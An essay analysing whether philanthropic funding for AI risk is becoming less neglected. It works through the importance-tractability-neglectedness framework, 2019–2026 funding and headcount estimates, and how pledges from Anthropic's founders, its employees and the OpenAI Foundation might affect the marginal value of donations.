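# Will AI risk become less neglected, and what that would do to the value of funding it

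## The argument and the terms it uses

Philanthropy aimed at AI risk pays for technical research, policy work, security, and training for people who want to enter the field. This work may lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. People could misuse a very powerful system, or the system could pursue a goal its designers never intended and do enormous damage by accident. Karnofsky (2016) described both dangers in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which made the case for funding the field at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

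Work on AI risk used to receive very little funding, which was a good part of its appeal to donors. Karnofsky called AI risk "highly neglected" and thought the work under way fell well short of what the field could productively use. Funding and attention have since grown fast, so a donation may now do less good than it once did. This worry rests on four premises.

1. Resources for reducing AI risk will grow.
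2. As those resources grow, the next dollar does less good.
3. Nothing else raises the value of that dollar enough to offset the fall.
4. The best alternative causes do not lose value as fast.

If all four hold, AI risk's advantage over other causes shrinks over time, and donors do best to fund AI risk early and other causes later.

"Give early" follows from the first three premises, provided that money invested for later doesn't grow faster than each dollar's usefulness falls. "Turn elsewhere later" also needs the fourth, since a smaller lead for AI risk isn't enough reason to switch. Suppose a dollar for AI risk does ten times as much good as a dollar for the best alternative, and growth in the field then cuts the value of the AI dollar to a fifth. The AI dollar still does twice as much good. The third premise, which is easy to overlook, is that other changes don't raise the value of AI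 risk funding as much as growth in spending lowers it. For example, evidence that dangerous systems are nearer than people thought, or harder to control, would make a dollar for AI risk worth more.

### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

The idea that scarce funding makes a cause attractive comes from a framework that effective altruists (people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good) usually call importance, tractability and neglectedness. The most exact version is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the work of a nonprofit that advises people on their careers. It uses the names scale and solvability for the first two factors, and makes each factor a ratio:

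- Scale: how much good comes from each percentage point of the problem that gets solved
- Solvability: how many percentage points get solved for each 1% added to the resources
- Neglectedness: by what percentage one more dollar raises those resources

When the three terms are multiplied together, the percentage points solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel. The result is the good that one more dollar does, which is what a donor wants to know.

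The argument measures new funding as a percentage increase in resources because the good a dollar does depends on how much is already being spent. Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on a problem, solving 1% of the problem saves 1,000 lives, and each 1% increase in resources solves another 0.1% of it. A donor who gives $100,000 raises resources by 1%, which solves 0.1% of the problem and saves 100 lives. If spending grows to $100 million and nothing else changes, the same donation raises resources by only 0.1%, which solves 0.01% of the problem and saves 10 lives.

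The formula is true by construction, because its units cancel whatever the numbers are, so it cannot show that extra dollars really do lose value. They lost value in the example because solvability stayed constant, so each 1% increase in spending produced the same progress at $100 million as at $10 million. 80,000 Hours thinks this is roughly realistic because people take the best opportunities first, and it judges that returns most likely diminish logarithmically (each doubling of total spending halves the value of the next dollar). But solvability can change as a field grows. Anthis (2018), writing for the Sentience Institute, noted that earlier work on AI risk had made some new contributions more useful, since a talented researcher could now easily find a job at an organisation devoted to the problem. *Against neglectedness* objects more broadly that the framework gives neglectedness too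 much weight.

In the framework's scoring system, every two points represent a factor of ten, so a problem with $100 million of direct annual spending scores 6 for neglectedness and one with $1 billion scores 4. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a comparison when two problems differ by at least four points in total, and treats a gap of three or less as more of a close call. If spending on a cause rose tenfold, a five-point lead over its rival would therefore shrink to three points, turning a fairly confident win into a close call.

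### What one more donation changes

The framework concerns marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar, which can be far below the average for all the dollars spent so far. If a programme's first $10 million saves 1,000 lives and the next $1 million saves 10, the average cost of saving a life is about $11,000, while the marginal cost is $100,000. A strong track record is evidence about the average. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, which compares AI safety with research on foods that don't depend on sunlight, gives results for the 100 millionth dollar spent on such foods. Alternatives to AI safety should also be judged at the margin, since their cost-effectiveness may fall as they receive more funding.

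Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a donation and what would have happened without it. If a donor pays for a safety workshop that would otherwise have gone ahead a month later, the counterfactual impact is that the workshop happens a month earlier.

Crowding out is the loss of a donation's effect when another funder would have paid anyway, or pays less in response. For example, suppose a foundation plans to cover a charity's whole budget of $1 million, but cuts its grant by $100,000 when a smaller donor gives that amount. The charity still has $1 million, and the smaller donor has in effect given the foundation $100,000 to spend as it likes.

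Crowding out and diminishing returns both make a donation achieve less, but the mechanisms differ. With diminishing returns, the full donation is added to the field's resources, but the field has less use for the extra money. With crowding out, the field's resources rise by less than the donation, perhaps by nothing. AI companies may unintentionally cause a version of crowding out. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies fund safety work because it protects their brands and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation, and that they do so up to the point where another dollar of it is no longer commercially worthwhile. Outside work of the same kind then usually changes the total little, while policy advocacy or more ambitious safety research can change it. The model is deliberately simplified, but if it is even roughly right, two equal donations to "AI safety"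 can have very different counterfactual impact.

### "Neglected" in three senses

People who disagree about whether AI risk is "still neglected" are often answering different questions.

One is whether it is less neglected than before. That is a matter of counting, and the answer is plainly yes.

Another question is whether AI risk is still neglected for its size, which calls for comparing its funding with that of other problems, or with what the field could use well. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropic funding for climate risk was roughly $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate of philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. This comparison leaves out spending by governments and companies. Anyone who thinks the two risks are of similar size will conclude from it that AI risk is badly underfunded, but people disagree about how large the AI risk is.

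The argument depends on a third question, which is whether the next dollar does less good than it used to. The answers to the other two questions don't settle this. A field can grow tenfold and remain far too small for the danger, while the next donation achieves only a tenth of what it once would have. But if estimates of the danger also grow tenfold, the return might not change at all.

Coefficient Giving also reports that it can typically point outside funders to opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation whose giving it advises. This estimate warrants some caution because it comes from a grantmaker assessing its own field. It suggests that good openings exist for new donors, but it covers only one point in time. Detecting a decline in the value of these openings would require tracking the ratio over several years against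 a fixed standard.

### What counts as AI risk spending

AI risk spending is money spent mainly to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, through technical research, policy work, security or training people for the field. This excludes most AI research, which, as Karnofsky pointed out, is not aimed at reducing these risks. Counting it would make the cause look crowded even when hardly anyone was working on it. The definition also excludes work on job losses from automation.

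Company research is hard to classify, because a team that stops a chatbot from saying things that embarrass the company may also learn something about controlling far more capable systems. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort. Its example is ageing, where most progress on prevention probably comes from general biomedical research, which receives much more money than anti-ageing research. It usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness and adjusts for indirect effort under solvability. It reasons that doubling the direct effort will achieve less if others have already tried many of the promising approaches by accident.

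The choice of which work to count can change which cause looks more neglected. Anthis compared AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) with moral circle expansion (widening the set of beings whose interests society takes seriously). He knew of only one organisation within effective altruism that explicitly worked on moral circle expansion with a focus on the far future, but many that did so for alignment. When he included farmed-animal charities whose methods served the same end, moral circle expansion had about $7.5 million in 2016, against an estimated $6.6 million for alignment, so it no longer looked more neglected. A donor can use either the narrow or the broad definition, but has to apply the same one to both causes and to every year compared. Otherwise, some of the apparent growth may be existing work that has been relabelled.

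### Who made the argument, and on what timescale

The four premises are a reconstruction from the work of different writers, most of whom had other purposes, and one of the earliest came to a partly opposite conclusion. Ord (2014), for the Global Priorities Project, asked when work on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-run potential) does the most good. He favoured early work if it built the movement, improved its direction or raised its capacity, and guessed that such work could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done now rather than later. But specific research done decades ahead could easily address the wrong problem or duplicate what others would have done anyway, so it might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. On this view, whether it is better to give early depends on what the money funds.

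In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) came much closer to the modern argument. He wrote that, all else equal, we should prefer earlier work because we don't know when the risks will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will work on these risks in future. Only people already working on the risks can prepare for AI that comes soon, while many others will have a chance to prepare for AI that comes late.

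He turned this into a small model, with S for AI arriving within 20 years and L for AI arriving in the 50 years after that:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here v is the value of an extra unit of work now, p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be, and r is the total resources the problem will have received by the time it needs solving. The last ratio is inverted because, with logarithmic returns, the value of extra work is proportional to 1/r. The median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work on the early scenario about three times as valuable even though that scenario is much less likely.

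The result depends almost entirely on the 10, which combines premises 1 and 2 into a single guess about future effort. Individual answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. With 1.4, the product falls below a half, which favours the later scenario. The later scenario also comes out ahead, by a factor of about 1.5, in a second model where work done today attracts more work later. Cotton-Barratt therefore claimed only weak support for a shift towards early scenarios. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* has since made the opposing case that a longer wait gives people who care about the problem time to build up resources and understanding before the critical period.

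All of this compares AI work with other AI work or with work on similar risks, and does not cover leaving AI for an unrelated cause. The closest early source on that question is Anthis, who argued that human self-interest would keep drawing resources to alignment because nearly everyone has a stake in AI not going wrong, while animals and other excluded beings have no comparable constituency. Karnofsky had already forecast the first part of this, expecting that many people would work to reduce the risks once transformative AI was very close. Neither estimated how fast returns would fall in either cause, so premise 4 began as a plausible guess about motives.

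The early writers were thinking in decades. Ord inferred from surveys of AI experts that most of the risk was some 25 to 35 years away, and Cotton-Barratt counted dates as late as 2035 as "soon". Much of the growth in funding has come faster than that. Coefficient Giving's climate comparison implies that philanthropy for AI safety and security came to several hundred million dollars in 2024, compared with an estimated $6.6 million for alignment in 2016. The two figures cover somewhat different work, but no plausible difference in definition would explain a gap that large.

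In December 2025, Kaufman (2025) applied the argument to his own giving in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*. He considered drawing on his savings to give more now, because employees of the AI company Anthropic, many of them sympathetic to effective altruism, might soon have a great deal to give away. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. He could give it $200,000 now or split that sum evenly between the two years. Giving the second $100,000 this year would add 9% to the charity's funding, compared with 1% next year. He also expected that good organisations would soon be limited by capacity rather than money, so early funds could help them prepare. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

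A horizon of a year or two weakens Ord's case for waiting, since a donor learns less in eighteen months than in thirty years. Kaufman's prediction also raises a problem for premise 4. Kaufman, who runs a pandemic-detection project, expected the new money to reach the kinds of work that people with his outlook support, not just AI charities, though he allowed that Anthropic could fail, the payout could be slow, or its employees could have other interests. If the money does spread that way, the next dollar for pandemic work will also do less good, and a donor who leaves AI because it is crowded will have to find a cause that the new money isn't reaching.

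## How much is spent on AI risk and how fast it has grown

There are no official figures for spending on AI risk, so estimates come from people who add up budgets and grant lists, and each defines the field differently. An early count, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), covers organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, when two groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did almost all of the work. Spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some kind of programme. The Centre forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but called this "a very loose guess". McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a later survey of funders, cites the Centre's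 work but gives a slightly lower figure for 2017, about $9 million.

McAleese's next figure, $40 million for 2019, comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017–2019, because the foundation often paid for three or more years at once, and added a guess at what smaller donors gave. It left out donors who didn't present their giving as effective altruism, and it called its figures "extremely rough". If the average included Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, that one grant would account for $10 million a year, a quarter of the figure.

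Some of the apparent fourfold rise between 2017 and 2019 comes from the two estimates using different methods. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to count money when organisations spent it, and included safety researchers at companies at a guessed $300,000 each, whereas 80,000 Hours counted donations.

Growth has also been uneven. McAleese estimates that the Future Fund, which drew its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August 2022. The fund shut down that November when FTX went bankrupt. In a comment on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a reader calculated that grants for longtermist work and existential risk, a broader category than AI, fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024.

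### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) has the most useful recent figures on how spending has grown. They cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people, and helping new organisations start). Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to this work in 2024 and about twice as much, $351 million, in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about three times the 2025 total.

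An advantage of this series is that one organisation is counting its own grants. Mixing sources can show growth that never happened. McAleese counted $63.6 million in 2024 grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) using public grant data, but the funder itself now reports $168 million for that year. Comparing his figure with the $351 million Coefficient Giving reports for 2025 would make its funding appear to have grown more than fivefold, when by its own account it doubled.

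Commitments are often paid out over several years, though. Coefficient Giving's recent awards include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If these count in full towards 2026, much of the work they fund will happen later. The work under way in 2026 has probably grown by less than the commitments. The description of the series also doesn't mention policy grants, which belong in AI risk spending, so Coefficient Giving's full total may be higher.

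Coefficient Giving says it is speeding up its AI giving because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and it wants organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. Its biosecurity grants have also jumped, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first eight or so months of 2026.

### Adding up the funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most detailed source on funding for the field as a whole. Manifund runs a website where people post project proposals and donors fund them. Its 1 November bulletin lists 13 funders, what each gave to AI safety in 2025, and what Manifund expects each to give in 2026.

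| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from plans it described in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit of its plans for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Money it plans to mobilise by the end of the year |
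| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from its main grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first grant round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The columns add up to about $0.57 billion and $1.85 billion, a 3.3-fold rise in one year. Manifund doesn't print these totals, and there are good reasons to be careful with them.

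Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. This probably matters little, since the 2026 total would fall by only about 3% even if every dollar from the Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot, Manifund and the small Transformative AI Fund were already counted in another row. The overlap is harder to bound for Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, because a gift it recommends could also appear under another funder's name.

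A bigger problem is that much of the 2026 column is planned spending. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Macroscopic's "up to" $100 million includes animal welfare. The Astralis figure is for money mobilised, some of which may be granted in 2027. Plans in this field sometimes fall through. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, which seems never to have materialised.

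Plans can also turn out too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, expected its main round to distribute $14–28 million but recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round for several donors, first expected $15–25 million and now expects about $45 million. But excluding the four funders with the least firm plans (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis) from both years reduces the totals to $476 million and $1.2 billion, and the growth factor to 2.5.

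Manifund's list has no 2025 entry for Astralis, so the 2025 total counts it as zero, though Astralis had raised and distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The list also omits other donors. Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies that donors gave $450–750 million to AI safety and security in 2024, about as much as the list's total for 2025. If donors outside the list gave, say, $300 million in each year, total philanthropy would have grown by a factor of 2.5.

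Unpublished grants also make the growth hard to measure. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $409 million, comes from the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, while its 2026 figure, $1 billion, comes from an announcement. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million for 2025 would make the overall growth factor 3.6. The public lists lag far behind the announcements, so outsiders can't yet check most of the $1 billion. By the autumn, the lists showed about $287 million for 2026, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August. They did not include its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution.

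Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants that may eventually make such checks easier (Manifund 2026). Trace had recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November, but that total includes guesses for funders that don't report their donations, and AI does most of the sorting by cause. The total also rises when Manifund finds old grants, so its growth is a poor measure of growth in giving.

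Despite these faults, philanthropic commitments very likely more than doubled in 2026. The estimate of a 3.3-fold increase is much less certain.

The errors affect the growth rate less over a longer period. Estimated spending grew from $40 million in 2019 to $566 million in 2025, which is about 55% a year, or a doubling every 19 months. If the 2019 figure was too high or too low by up to a factor of two, annual growth was between 39% and 75%. Even the cautious estimate for 2026, growth by a factor of 2.5 (150%), is well above that range.

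This pace depends heavily on one fortune. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of Manifund's total for 2025 and 54% for 2026. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. McAleese put his wealth at over $12 billion. If Coefficient Giving's AI grants tripled again in each of the next two years, they would cost $3 billion and then $9 billion, together roughly his whole fortune. Growth at the 2026 rate can't last long unless other donors, such as people made rich by AI companies, supply most of the money.

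### How many people do the work

The equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers worked on AI safety in September 2025. Around 600 did technical research, and 500 did policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. An earlier version of the same count found about 400 people in 2022, of whom 300 were technical.

The compiler searched for organisations that work on AI safety, with help from an AI research tool, and then used each one's website to estimate how many of its staff were relevant. This produced a list of 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. The list leaves out people who work on AI safety at organisations with some other main purpose, which is common in universities, and it misses many Chinese groups. Individual entries can be much too low or much too high. The list has 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where a member of staff estimated 18. It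 has 25 at a Cambridge centre where perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant, according to someone who works there. One organisation, Apart Research, appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40.

Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is 40% a year. The true rate may be lower, because some of the rise comes from better counting: the newer list also gives higher numbers for earlier years than the old one did. A curve fitted to the technical list since 2010 gives 21% a year. Counts made with different methods can't be combined into one trend. For example, 80,000 Hours estimated from a survey of effective altruists that 430 highly engaged people were already working on AI in 2019, more than the list of organisations shows for the whole field three years later.

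No comparable count for 2026 exists yet, and the 2025 figure may already be badly out of date. AI safety fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice the field's 2025 workforce, though many of them may not find a job in the field.

So far, money seems to have grown faster than the number of people. One reason is that the same work can become more expensive. The Centre for Effective Altruism noted in 2017 that a researcher who left a thinly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would add roughly ten times as much to its spending total, even if they kept doing the same research. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries. Both can be worth paying for, but they mean that three times the money doesn't buy three times as many researchers. Dollar totals therefore overstate how crowded the research has become, although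 donors have to pay the higher prices too.

### Compared with spending on AI itself

All of these sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on building AI. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Capital spending is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The total includes some spending unrelated to AI, but excludes salaries and all other AI companies.

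According to Manifund's figures, philanthropy for AI risk nearly doubled relative to this capital spending, from about $1.40 per $1,000 in 2025 to about $2.55 in 2026. The dollar gap still widened, because capital spending rose by $315 billion and AI risk philanthropy by $1.3 billion, or about $245 of new investment for each new philanthropic dollar.

Philanthropy is only part of AI risk spending, since governments and AI companies also pay for safety work. But even if they spent ten times as much as donors, the total would be less than 3% of the four companies' capital spending. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that AI companies' investment in safety staff looks like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

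Safety's share of AI spending is the wrong measure of neglectedness for a donor who wants to know what the next dollar does. By the 80,000 Hours definition, AI risk has become less neglected, because a $1 million gift would have raised Manifund's 2025 total by 0.18% but raises the 2026 total by only 0.05%. The four companies' $725 billion is not part of that calculation. If they cancelled half of their data centres, safety's share would double, but no more people would be working on safety and the same projects would still need money.

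Investment in AI may also affect the value of a donation by bringing dangerous systems closer, giving safety researchers more models to study, or pushing up the salaries that nonprofits have to match. Those effects belong under scale and solvability, and a donor has to estimate them directly because the ratio of the two budgets doesn't measure them. There is also no obvious ratio to aim for, since a new data centre can cost billions of dollars, while a good method for detecting deception in one AI system might work on many others at little extra cost.

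The share of AI spending that goes to reducing risk is more useful for judging whether society takes the danger seriously, which is close to whether AI risk is neglected for its size. A quarter of one percent looks very low to anyone who thinks there is a real chance of catastrophe. Headcounts are better for judging how much research the field can do this year and whether there are people to hire with new money. The argument about giving early depends on growth in AI risk spending itself.

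## Donations from people made rich by AI companies

Anthropic's founders and employees, and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, have promised or set aside about $500 billion for philanthropy, roughly 40 times Moskovitz's fortune. A few percent of that would transform the field, but very little has been spent so far, and most may go to other causes.

The AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to a Fortune (2026) article based partly on an interview with one of them, Daniela Amodei. An Associated Press story carried by KSL puts that pledge at $112 billion at the offering price, which implies that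 the founders own a little under a tenth of the company.

Anthropic also matches the shares that its employees give to charity. About half of employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

Anthropic itself also plans to give away shares. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the offering price. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. The fund will be a company that Anthropic owns, not a charity, so that it can pay individuals as well as nonprofits. Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

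Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee programme together cover roughly 20% of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. That is about $300 billion at the offering price. Subtracting the fund and the founders' pledge leaves about $113 billion for employees' gifts and the company's match.

The OpenAI Foundation kept control of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025. The foundation valued its stake at about $167 billion at the end of that year, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). OpenAI said at the restructuring that the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and AI resilience. The foundation already owns its shares,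 so its giving doesn't depend on anyone keeping a personal promise.

### Ransohoff's estimate

The best-known estimate of what all this could add to yearly giving comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, did some "napkin math" in May, when investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion and Anthropic at about $900 billion. She added up three sources of money:

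- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, worth about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders own about 13% of the company and have pledged 80% of that, or about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees will give about $60 billion. An earlier estimate was $20–40 billion when the company was worth $350 billion. Scaling it up with the company's value would give $51–103 billion, so her figure is near the cautious end.

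The total is $370 billion. She assumed that donors would want to spend 10% of it each year, which gives $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and donors wanted to spend 15% a year because they were worried about the arrival of advanced AI, the figure would be $111 billion, which she rounds to about $100 billion. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity.

Ransohoff didn't treat her estimate of $37 billion a year as a minimum, although the Associated Press described it as "at least" that much. She wrote that the companies could stumble, that their stock market debuts could be delayed, and that donors could spend far more cautiously. She also called her numbers spending targets, because donors who can't find enough projects they like won't spend the money.

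Her total looks low now that Anthropic has gone public. The founders own a smaller share than she assumed, but the company is worth more, and it had not yet announced the Public Benefit Fund when she wrote.

| Source of money | Ransohoff, May 2026 ($ billion) | At Anthropic's offering price ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 220 |
| Anthropic's founders | 90 | 112 |
| Anthropic's employees, with the company's match | 60 | 113 |
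| Public Benefit Fund | not yet announced | 75 |
| Total | 370 | 520 |
| 10% a year | 37 | 52 |

The 10% payout rate is the weakest part of the estimate, because most of the founders' pledge is still personal wealth and a founder could hold the shares for decades without breaking the promise. Ransohoff calls the rate conservative because foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%, but those averages cover only money that donors have already handed over. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that gives the donor a tax deduction on paying in and lets them recommend grants later.

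The OpenAI Foundation, the largest item in the table, has so far given much more slowly than Ransohoff assumes. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025. Since then it has approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which cites the New York Times. That pace of $1.5 billion a year is far more than in 2025, but it is less than 1% of $220 billion. Ransohoff's assumption would mean $22 billion a year. At the current pace, the $25 billion commitment would take almost 17 years.

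### When the shares can be sold

Shareholders in a newly listed company usually agree not to sell their shares for a time. Anthropic's founders have to keep most of their shares until about November 2027, a year after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. From about May 2027 they may transfer up to 29% of the holdings the agreement covers, which would be roughly $40 billion at the offering price.

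Employees can sell sooner. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they must set the price, date and number of shares in advance, and many will then have to wait 60 days before selling. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

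The founders already have some cash. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* identifies them as the sellers of 23.65 million shares in the offering, which would have brought them almost $2 billion before tax. That is slightly more than the total Manifund expects its listed funders to give to AI safety in 2026. The founders could therefore make gifts that are very large for this field before the restrictions end.

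The value of the pledges also changes with the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at about $97, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). This two-day fall reduced the value of the founders' pledge from about $150 billion to $119 billion. MarketWatch's columnist expects billions of newly saleable shares to weigh on the price over the next year, which is when donors will first be able to sell large numbers of shares.

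### Whether donors will follow through

Many rich people have promised to give away most of their money, but Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Bill Hewlett and Bill Gates built huge foundations, while Steve Jobs reportedly never took up public philanthropy, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Founders who did give usually started long after their companies went public, often in retirement.

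Elon Musk is a more recent example. He signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of one's wealth, in 2012. JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) reports that his foundation held about $16 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away just under $400 million that year. That is about 2.5% of its assets. More than three quarters of the donations went to another nonprofit that Musk had founded, which shows that money can reach a foundation and still do very little for outside charities.

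The best precedent for Anthropic's founders is probably Moskovitz. He and Tuna launched Good Ventures in 2011, around the time Facebook went public. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, some of it from other donors. That averages about $650 million a year, or roughly 5% of Moskovitz's current fortune. So even an unusually committed donor, with professional staff and a long head start, has given at about half the rate Ransohoff assumes.

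Sceptics within effective altruism have made a similar case about Anthropic, arguing that public statements about giving prove little because billionaires make them all the time. One would remain sceptical even if the founders had already put shares in a donor-advised fund, and would like them to sell a combined $1 billion of stock and give all of it to charities. The sceptics prefer to count donations as they happen rather than estimate them from the size of a pledge.

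Many nonprofits share this caution because of the collapse of FTX. Groups had planned around grants from its Future Fund, and the promised money disappeared when the exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Some groups also risked losing grants they had already received, because FTX's estate could demand them back.

The second problem is unlikely to recur. Kaufman pointed out to Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of honestly earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Anthropic also has a real product and revenue. But a charity that hires staff expecting a grant is in trouble if the grant doesn't come, whether because of fraud or a falling share price.

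Having several donors offers less protection than it seems to, because a crash in AI shares would hit Anthropic's founders, its employees, the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation at the same time. It might also reduce what Tuna and Moskovitz can give, since they invested early in Anthropic and moved that stake to a nonprofit in 2025.

There are good reasons to think these donors will be different. Many of them expect AI to transform the world soon, which gives them little reason to plan a foundation that lasts a century. Soskis thinks the sense of "extreme peril" around AI, along with its promise, should make its donors give more urgently than earlier ones. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, says people in AI are already giving (though his company benefits if they do). Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts, which gives them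 a strong incentive to donate. Once shares are in a donor-advised fund, the donor can't take them back, although the fund may be slow to spend them.

However, someone who expects AI to transform the economy may also expect Anthropic's shares to multiply in value, and so may hold them in order to give more later. Transformer reported that when Anthropic let employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, buyers struggled to find people willing to sell. This is some evidence that staff believe in the company, but it doesn't show that they will give quickly.

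Employees seem likely to donate first, and the founders' donations are much harder to predict. Seven people control $112 billion of the total, so the outcome depends heavily on their decisions.

### How much could reach AI risk

Most of the institutions' money looks likely to go to things other than AI risk. The main example Anthropic gives for its Public Benefit Fund is helping workers displaced by AI, which is not AI risk spending. Anthropic says it keeps safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value.

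Most of the OpenAI Foundation's grant money also seems to be for causes other than AI risk. In May it set aside $250 million for AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. The $130 million of AI resilience grants the foundation described in June would be about 13% of the $1 billion it has approved, and only part of that $130 million is for AI risk. Manifund's guess of $250 million for AI safety would be a quarter of the $1 billion.

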